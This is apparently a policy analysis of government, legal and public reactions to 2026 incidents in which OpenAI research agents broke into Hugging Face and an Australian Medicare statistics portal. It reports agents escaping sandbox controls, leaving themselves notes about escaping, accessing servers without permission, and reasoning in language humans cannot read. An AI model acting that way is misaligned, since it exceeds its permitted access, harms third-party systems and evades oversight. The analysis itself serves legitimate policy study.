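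President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the final text rules out using the order to create compulsory licences. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter period and the voluntary terms to David Sacks, a White House adviser who opposed colleagues seeking a mandatory arrangement.

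Even a mandatory pre-release review would probably have missed the breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage.

Two days after the order, six House members from both parties published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, report safety incidents to federal regulators and let independent auditors check their compliance. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed that provision.

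| Measure | Position when the breach happened | Would it have covered a failure in internal testing? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes for planning; for reporting, only in extreme cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Not yet |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Awaiting signature or just signed | Not yet |
| June executive order | In force, but voluntary for developers | No, it concerns models nearing release |
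| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly, depending on how it defined an incident |

### From the first letters to California's lawsuit

| Date (2026) | Action | Whom it binds | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | A House panel asks OpenAI for a briefing | Nobody | No law has followed |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | Nobody directly | Alabama went on to investigate |
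| 20 August | Alabama issues a subpoena | OpenAI, which must produce documents or contest it | No findings announced |
| Early September | Senator Hawley opens an inquiry | Nobody, since he sent a letter and not a subpoena | No law has followed |
| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to draft AI safety rules | State agencies | No new duty on developers |
| 29 September | A legal group, LASST, sues OpenAI | Nobody, unless a court orders it | No injunction announced |
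| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | OpenAI | The state has since sued |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on rogue agents | Nobody | No law has followed |
| By October | White House sets up an AI task force | No developer | No standards for agents announced |
| 20 October | Federal agencies list ten practices | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Nobody, unless the state wins or OpenAI settles | Undecided |
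| 7 December | California senators introduce AI bills | Nobody | Newly introduced |

On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, a US House panel requested a briefing on it (Reuters, 2026, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*). The same day, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. All were Republicans (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They wanted the company to preserve every record of the breach, including the notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A letter like this is not a court order, but a company that destroys records after receiving one will have trouble justifying that to a judge.

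The letter said OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes", as quoted in Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Those laws apply to any business. Attorneys general turned to them because no more specific law fitted, much as the FTC had done with ChoicePoint.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The proposed changes, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), would require developers to monitor models still in training or testing for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

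OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not have covered the best early warning, the agents' break-in at OpenAI's own package server, because no other organisation's data was at risk there. OpenAI's request was also partly self-interested, since an amended law would impose on its rivals costs that it had already taken on. But having publicly asked for a rule, OpenAI will find it awkward to fight one. The request was poorly timed, because California's legislature finished its session ten days later.

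In September, Newsom acted without the legislature and told state agencies to draft safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A governor's order can start this work, but the agencies need authority from a statute before they can impose the resulting rules on a private company.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley was reacting to OpenAI's own account of the breach, which he said left out important details, and to Anthropic researchers' recent estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. In the letter, Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the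 test "reckless". Altman declined an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing.

The ten practices came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the National Security Agency. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Companies face no penalty for ignoring them, but a judge deciding whether a developer was careless could consider what the government had advised.

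The White House task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has produced less. On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the task force to set security standards for autonomous agents (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Most of their letter was about using AI to defend banks, hospitals and utilities from attackers, which is a different problem from a developer losing control of its own agents.

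### California against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most serious legal consequence so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He considers the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

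The case relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that uncontrolled agents put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because the state has to show that the public is in danger now, and OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July.

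The deception claim resembles the case against Cruise. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Such a gap is easier to prove than how safe a training environment ought to be. It may have an innocent explanation, such as incidents that were minor or still under investigation. A company also has no general duty to publish every failure, so California has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

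The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a violation, and a million recipients would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

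A court order would probably matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, and a settlement could require outside audits for years, as ChoicePoint's did. An earlier agreement may give him another way to put pressure on the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, which required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. But neither a court order nor that agreement would bind other companies, such as Anthropic and Google.

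### Who is liable when an agent breaks in

In his letter, Hawley asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A person who broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials would clearly be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information.

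An AI agent is not a person under that law, so prosecutors would have to show that a human had the required intent. OpenAI's staff meant to run a hacking test inside a sandbox, and there is no evidence that any of them meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. On 27 June some of them traced suspicious activity to the test and let it continue. A prosecutor could call that reckless, but under the federal act, recklessness about the damage matters only if someone has intentionally gained access without permission, and no human had.

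The law is much easier to apply when a human uses AI as a tool. At the 30 September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker used an AI system, which pointed the way to the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, but the attacker's intention was clear. The June executive order addresses such cases by directing the Department of Justice to pursue individuals who use AI to break into computers.

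Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is suing OpenAI in civil court under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's law requires the access to be knowing, so LASST faces a problem similar to the prosecutors'. It may also have to show that it has the right to sue, which the law normally gives to the computer's owner or user. In this case, that would be Hugging Face.

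To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss, but not that the company intended harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 4% to 1%. It would prevent $15 million of expected harm, so a company that left it out was arguably careless. But a court has to estimate those figures, and the developer has nearly all the information. The industry is also too new to have settled standards of care.

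Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that negligence, product-liability and consumer protection laws might cover some incidents, but he expected years of confusing case law. He urged Congress to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

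The main argument for strict liability is that developers know far more than victims about what their agents might do. If developers had to pay for every accident, they would have to estimate the risk themselves, and courts would not need to judge their engineering decisions. Criminal law also has a precedent for liability without intent. In *Dotterweich*, the misbranded-drugs case, the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had written the drug law to protect people who could not protect themselves.

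There are good arguments against making developers strictly liable for accidents. An accident may result partly from the instructions and passwords a customer gave the agent, so making the developer pay for everything would leave customers with less reason to be careful. A catastrophic accident could cost more than any company can pay. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else has noticed. Congress limited a similar problem in 2022 by restricting the use of cyber incident reports in lawsuits, and it could do the same for reports of AI agent incidents.

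Strict liability has almost the opposite problem with warning shots, because the losses may be too small to deter the developer. Hugging Face's losses were probably small compared with OpenAI's revenue, so even Hawley's broad rule would have cost OpenAI little. Ohm's narrower rule would not have applied, because the breach caused no injury and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Strict liability would do most to deter accidents that cause heavy losses but that the developer can survive, so it is a poor substitute for a duty to report near misses.

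### Reporting and the argument about China

Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know the scale of the problem because many agent incidents never become public. The allegation of 80 incidents against 27, made seven weeks later, gives his concern some support. A reporting duty would help only if developers could tell when something had gone wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the hearing that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in language that humans could not fully understand. When a senator asked how far off such communication was, Hobbhahn said it had already appeared 12 months earlier.

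Senators disagreed over whether stricter rules would give China a lead. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would hurt American companies if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

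Peters and Ernst were mainly arguing against a slowdown, and most of the proposed measures would not cause one. Filing a report within 72 hours takes some staff time, but monitoring requires about 20% extra computing by OpenAI's figures, and a competitor that skipped it could train more for the same money. Gallego's point is sound for agents that Chinese companies release to the public, but weaker for tests inside a laboratory, where censors have less reason to look and a failure might stay secret.

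Diplomacy could eventually make the argument less important. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A working channel might reassure senators that China faces the same failures, but it puts no duty on any American company.

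### What the breach caused and what was already coming

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, was probably not a response to the breach. The governor signed it in July, but legislators most likely passed it by the end of May, before Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and an Illinois bill passed after 31 May cannot normally take effect before the following June without a three-fifths majority. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act the previous December.

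The federal practices also grew out of work that began before the breach. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to include AI incidents in the government's emergency procedures, and Raunak and Cihon (2026), both at NIST, presented that work on 14 May. CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries had published advice on adopting AI agents on 1 May. The breach may have sped up the October document and made rogue agents its focus, but a similar document would probably have appeared anyway.

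Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI have little to do with the breach. Florida sued on 1 June over ChatGPT's risks to the public, and its claims already included strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that these suits accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

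Without the breach, there would have been no preservation letter, no Alabama or California subpoenas about it, no Hawley inquiry in that form, and no LASST suit. OpenAI probably would not have asked for a stronger SB 53. California's own lawsuit also centres on the breach, though it draws on later incidents too. So far, these investigations, requests and claims have produced information and pressure. Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at Berkeley, suspects much of the activity is "churn", although he thinks some of it could have real effect.

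### Proposals, authority and defenders

Before July, legislators already had the vetoed SB 1047, three state laws and a federal draft to work from. Most of this text concerned catastrophes or the release of new models, so OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 is the closest fit for the breach. The amendment is short and would attach to an existing law, as Copeland's premarket review section did in 1938. California's new legislature could take it up in 2027.

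The bills that California senators announced on 7 December, when the legislature convened, go much further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Shutdown plans may be fairly easy to pass, since OpenAI already says it can stop a research model within seconds. A moratorium would stop work that the largest companies consider essential. If the sponsors tie the two together, they risk repeating the CFTC's mistake with Regulation AT, which combined widely accepted risk controls with a demand for source code.

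Existing authority is the weakest of the early signs. After the flash crash, the SEC could write rules for exchanges within weeks. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers, and the June order was written to avoid creating it. Attorneys general can punish deception and negotiate settlements, but they act after the harm and against one company at a time. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argues that the state still must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

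The state laws have some organised defenders. METR, Apollo Research and LASST want stronger rules, and Illinois's audit requirement will create paid work for firms, giving them a reason to defend it. There is also a small professional community that can keep the subject under discussion after the public loses interest, as a similar community did for earthquake safety. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Those who work at AI companies may be less willing to support rules their employers dislike.

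The largest threat to the state laws is federal preemption, an issue that also helped stop a national privacy law. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend state rules on model development for three years but impose federal duties in their place. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise has signalled support for overriding more state law than the draft does and worries that it does too little to protect innovation. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposes the draft in its current form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

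## Australia's response to the breach of its Medicare data portal

Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach with letters and a hearing, while Australia's government responded to a smaller breach by promising a law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. As far as anyone knows, it reached no personal records. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, compulsory incident reports and heavy penalties. None of these was law by early December, and the government had been preparing AI legislation before it heard about the breach.

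### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that pays Medicare benefits.

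The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, the company had confirmed that its agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, including one that held a research database belonging to New South Wales's crime statistics bureau.

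### Who knew, and when

In late November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. These documents and press reports together give an unusually detailed timeline.

| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
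| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out |
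| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review |

Albanese counted 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 55 days or so. It found the breach while searching old records after the Hugging Face incident, then told nobody in Australia for about 29 days. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay to about 58 days, but shortening it further would have required better monitoring.

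Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said the company had since learned to give notice even with partial information. OpenAI also chose a poor channel, writing to an address meant for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Sam Altman met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and did not mention the breach.

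Unlike Cruise, OpenAI reported itself, and Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. This makes penalties harder to design, because a company that expects punishment has less reason to search its old records.

The government was also slow. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, did little over a weekend, and took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Two years earlier, GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the national auditor, ANAO, had rated the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective". Services Australia agreed to 10 recommendations from that audit, according to ANAO.

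In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Ministers therefore did not experience the surprise that Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires. They used their few days' head start to present the breach as OpenAI's failure, with a review already under way.

### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, working with Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and other agencies. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review covered reporting duties, the government's own procedures, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the full report, for what Albanese suggested were national security reasons, and published it later.

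PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that government agencies' tested procedures for malicious attacks didn't suit an unintended intrusion by a company's own software. Staff weren't sure how new the problem was, so no one considered its wider implications early on. These admissions are more convincing than Marles's remark that the report confirmed the country's "really good cybersecurity protections", because Services Australia helped with the review even though it had handled the incident slowly itself.

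Many of the recommendations commit the government to very little. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it commits the government only to considering the idea. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out on the day that the recommendations created no duty and set no start date. The fourth would protect companies that report incidents and near misses, along the lines of an existing Australian rule that limits how officials can use information companies volunteer about cyberattacks. This would help avoid punishing companies for being honest, much as the 2022 American reporting law tried to do.

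### The planned regulator

Albanese went further than the review when he released its recommendations, saying a new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six obligations the companies would face: keeping models secure throughout development and use, managing serious risks, notifying the government of cybersecurity incidents, allowing independent assessments, publishing safety frameworks, and keeping up with changes in the rules.

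The Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified assessors would come from. It has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because METR and Redwood needed days inside OpenAI's offices to understand one breach, and few people anywhere have done that kind of work.

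Enforcing the rules against a foreign company will also be difficult. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia attracted some of the computing used to train frontier models. The review made a similar point about gaining leverage. Australia already has some leverage because OpenAI could lose its sales there. But the Australian market is much less valuable than the American drug market, which gives the FDA its influence.

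### How a "failure to prevent" offence would work

Australia's main hacking offences, like the American one, depend on what a person intended or knew. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agent to attack the portal. The review therefore suggested a new offence, under which a company would be guilty if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that an employee intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

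Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The review's wording for AI makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, which suggests prosecutors would have to prove it. Who has to prove this could decide many cases, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own precautions.

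If the AI offence had been in force in June, OpenAI would clearly have counted as the model's developer. It is less certain that the model's conduct would have counted as harmful, because it ran commands on a government server without permission but took no personal data, and officials have not yet defined harm. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps, citing the missing safeguards and the fact that OpenAI staff had noticed other agents getting around restrictions about three weeks earlier. OpenAI could answer that nobody had yet seen an agent break into a government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case.

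When reporters asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. The Guardian, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalty for the breach.

The review also offered a narrower option, criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulations. Such breaches would be easier to prove, since a court would compare the company's conduct with a written duty, but the regulations would have to exist first. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. As described so far, the "failure to prevent" offence would not satisfy him, because it applies to the company, and companies are usually punished with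 fines.

### Announced, drafted and enacted

Australia had changed direction on AI before anyone in its government knew about the breach. In its response to a Senate inquiry (the copy is dated April 2026), the government still said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). By 15 July, a day before Hugging Face announced its own breach, Albanese was promising compulsory national standards for large data centres and a new Office of AI (Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026).

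In September, shortly before the Medicare breach became public, the government published PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on AI training and data centres. The paper proposed incident reporting as a condition of training frontier models in Australia, as Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Planned before the breach became public? |
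|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulator, penalties and six obligations | Announced, with a bill due in 2027 | AI standards were, but they centred on data centres and training |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | An option for officials to study | No |
| Incident reports on frontier training in Australia | Consultation | Yes |
| Rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more | Consultation | Yes |
| Further privacy reform | Draft bill | Yes |
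| Duty of care for online platforms | Draft bill | Yes |
| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Enacted, applies from 10 December | Yes, since 2024 |

The September proposal would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because the agent almost certainly ran on computers abroad, as OpenAI's planned data centre in Sydney was still waiting for approval. The November announcement covers AI companies more generally, which seems to be the most important change the breach prompted.

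### Why Canberra promised more than Washington

Australia's existing plans probably shaped its response most. Albanese had already committed his government to AI legislation, so his ministers could add a regulator and a reporting duty to a bill they already planned to write. The closest American equivalents were a House discussion draft and a voluntary executive order.

A prime minister with a majority can also make a more credible promise than a president can. Albanese's Labor Party controls the House of Representatives but needs votes from other parties in the Senate, and there are signs that it could get them. A committee with members from both main parties, set up in August, recommended putting independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*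 (2026). Its co-chair comes from the opposition Liberal Party. The agreement has limits, since one senator suspected political interference after the government was accused of vetting the committee's letter (The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026)).

The American worry about losing a race with China has little influence in Australia, because OpenAI is foreign and Australia has no frontier developer of its own. But Australia does want the industry's money. Economists expect data-centre construction worth A$150 billion by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have local partners seeking approval for huge sites, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). For now this helps the government, because companies waiting for permission to build are unlikely to oppose it publicly. OpenAI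 and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome compulsory incident reporting.

The breach was harder to ignore than one at Hugging Face, which few voters anywhere have heard of, because most Australians rely on Medicare. Albanese himself called the direct effects minor, and no patient records were stolen, so the breach had few visible victims. But the portal belonged to the government, so ministers had to explain the breach themselves.

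OpenAI's late disclosure was easy to understand and condemn, and the company couldn't dispute the dates. It had told Hugging Face about its connection to the breach there a day after it began tracing it, but it waited about four weeks to tell Australia. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The delay best explains why rapid notification became so prominent in the November plans, but it can't explain why Australia was preparing an AI bill at all.

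So far, the difference is that Australia has promised legislation and the other government has not. Australia is still behind California in duties already in force, because California's SB 53 applies now. Pressure from Washington could still weaken the Australian bill. The Trump administration already objects to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its plans to charge platforms that carry news, and it would have another grievance if Australia passed a law that fines American AI companies.

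### What followed the Optus and Medibank breaches

Australia has made promises like these before. In September 2022 Optus, a telecommunications company, announced that an attacker had obtained records on up to 9.8 million people. In October Medibank, a health insurer, disclosed a breach that turned out to affect 9.7 million. Criminals published some customers' medical claims after Medibank refused to pay a ransom. The victims of these breaches were far more visible than anyone affected by the Medicare breach.

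Ministers promised much heavier penalties and a thorough update of the Privacy Act. The penalties passed quickly, with Parliament approving the bill on 28 November, 67 days after the Optus announcement. The bill raised the maximum fine for a serious or repeated privacy violation from A$2.22 million to at least A$50 million, and more for companies with large gains or turnover. Legislators could work from a draft the previous government had published in 2021, which would have raised the maximum to at least A$10 million.

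The other reforms took far longer. A review begun before the breaches produced 116 proposals in February 2023, and that September the government agreed to 38 outright and 68 in principle. Parliament passed a first group in late 2024, including a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. That group omitted some of the changes businesses disliked most, such as ending the exemption for most small firms. A further bill was still a draft in 2026. The consultation described in the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) closed on 18 September, almost four years after the Optus announcement.

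The higher fines did not apply to the companies whose breaches had prompted them. The privacy regulator sued Medibank in 2024 and Optus in 2025 under the old maximum, because the breaches happened before the increase. For the same reason, new AI penalties would almost certainly not apply to OpenAI's conduct in June.

Raising a fine mostly means changing a number in a law that a regulator already enforces. The AI plans need a new regulator, a budget, specialist staff, and definitions of terms such as "incident" and "frontier", so they are more like the slow part of privacy reform. Compulsory reporting is the part most likely to arrive on time, since the two companies most affected have said they want it. The criminal offence is the easiest to postpone, because the government has promised only to consider it.

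### Britain and the European Union

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. A voluntary code that OpenAI signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a research model it never meant to release. In Britain, the most visible response came from the UK AI Security Institute, which investigated how its own July test had led Claude to attack a real software project and published the results in October. The institute depends on companies' cooperation to test their models and cannot fine them or order them to stop training. In 2024, Britain's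 government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but none was in force when the breaches happened.

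## Public attitudes before and after the 2026 incidents

Most Americans already wanted stricter rules for AI before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Two national polls that repeated earlier questions after that date found no increase in concern, although a third reported that concern was rising quickly. The incidents seem to have confirmed an opinion that people already held. The incidents did not make AI a leading issue in the November midterm elections, where the AI question that influenced voters was where to build data centres.

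### Opinion before the breach became public

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best baseline because 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in its second survey had also answered the first one about four months earlier. Fox News (2026) and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) report polls taken between those two surveys.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | People asked | Question | Answer |
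|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March; 16 June–19 July | 1,330, then 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel | Has the government regulated AI too little, too much or about the right amount? | Too little: 65%, then 68% |
| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters, picked at random from a voter file | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | Extremely or very urgent: 77% |
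| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels | Which is better, mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |

Annenberg's second survey ended three days after Hugging Face announced the breach and two days before OpenAI's admission, so it belongs with the baseline. The three-point rise in "too little" responses was within sampling error (95% confidence interval, −2.1 to +7.2 points).

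The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation, and it used the kind of panel that anyone can sign up for. Such panels can produce very inaccurate results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

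The institute's most quoted figure, that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, comes from an agree-or-disagree question. Such questions tend to overstate support because some people agree with almost anything. The institute also tested eight ways of asking about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The high level of support is probably real, because even the lowest of these figures is a majority and Fox News, which does not share the institute's cause, found that 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

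The institute's claim that party differences are "negligible" is weaker. The institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured mandatory standards. In Annenberg's second survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Part of that gap may reflect opinions of the Trump administration, because Annenberg asked about the government's record, whereas the institute asked about a policy.

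Opinion of AI had been worsening for some time. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, although it had been 40% in 2023. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the more concerned outnumbered the more excited by only about two to one.

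Pew Research Center published findings from its June survey in August and September, including *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Readers who go by the publication dates could mistake these findings for a reaction to the breach.

### The same questions asked again

YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reports that at the end of May, 65% of adult US citizens thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 63% on 25–27 July, days after OpenAI's admission.

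The two polls had margins of error of 3.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is 4.8 points (the square root of 3.5² + 3.3²). The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 6.8 points and a rise of 2.8. These margins are approximate because YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but a large rise in alarm would still have shown up.

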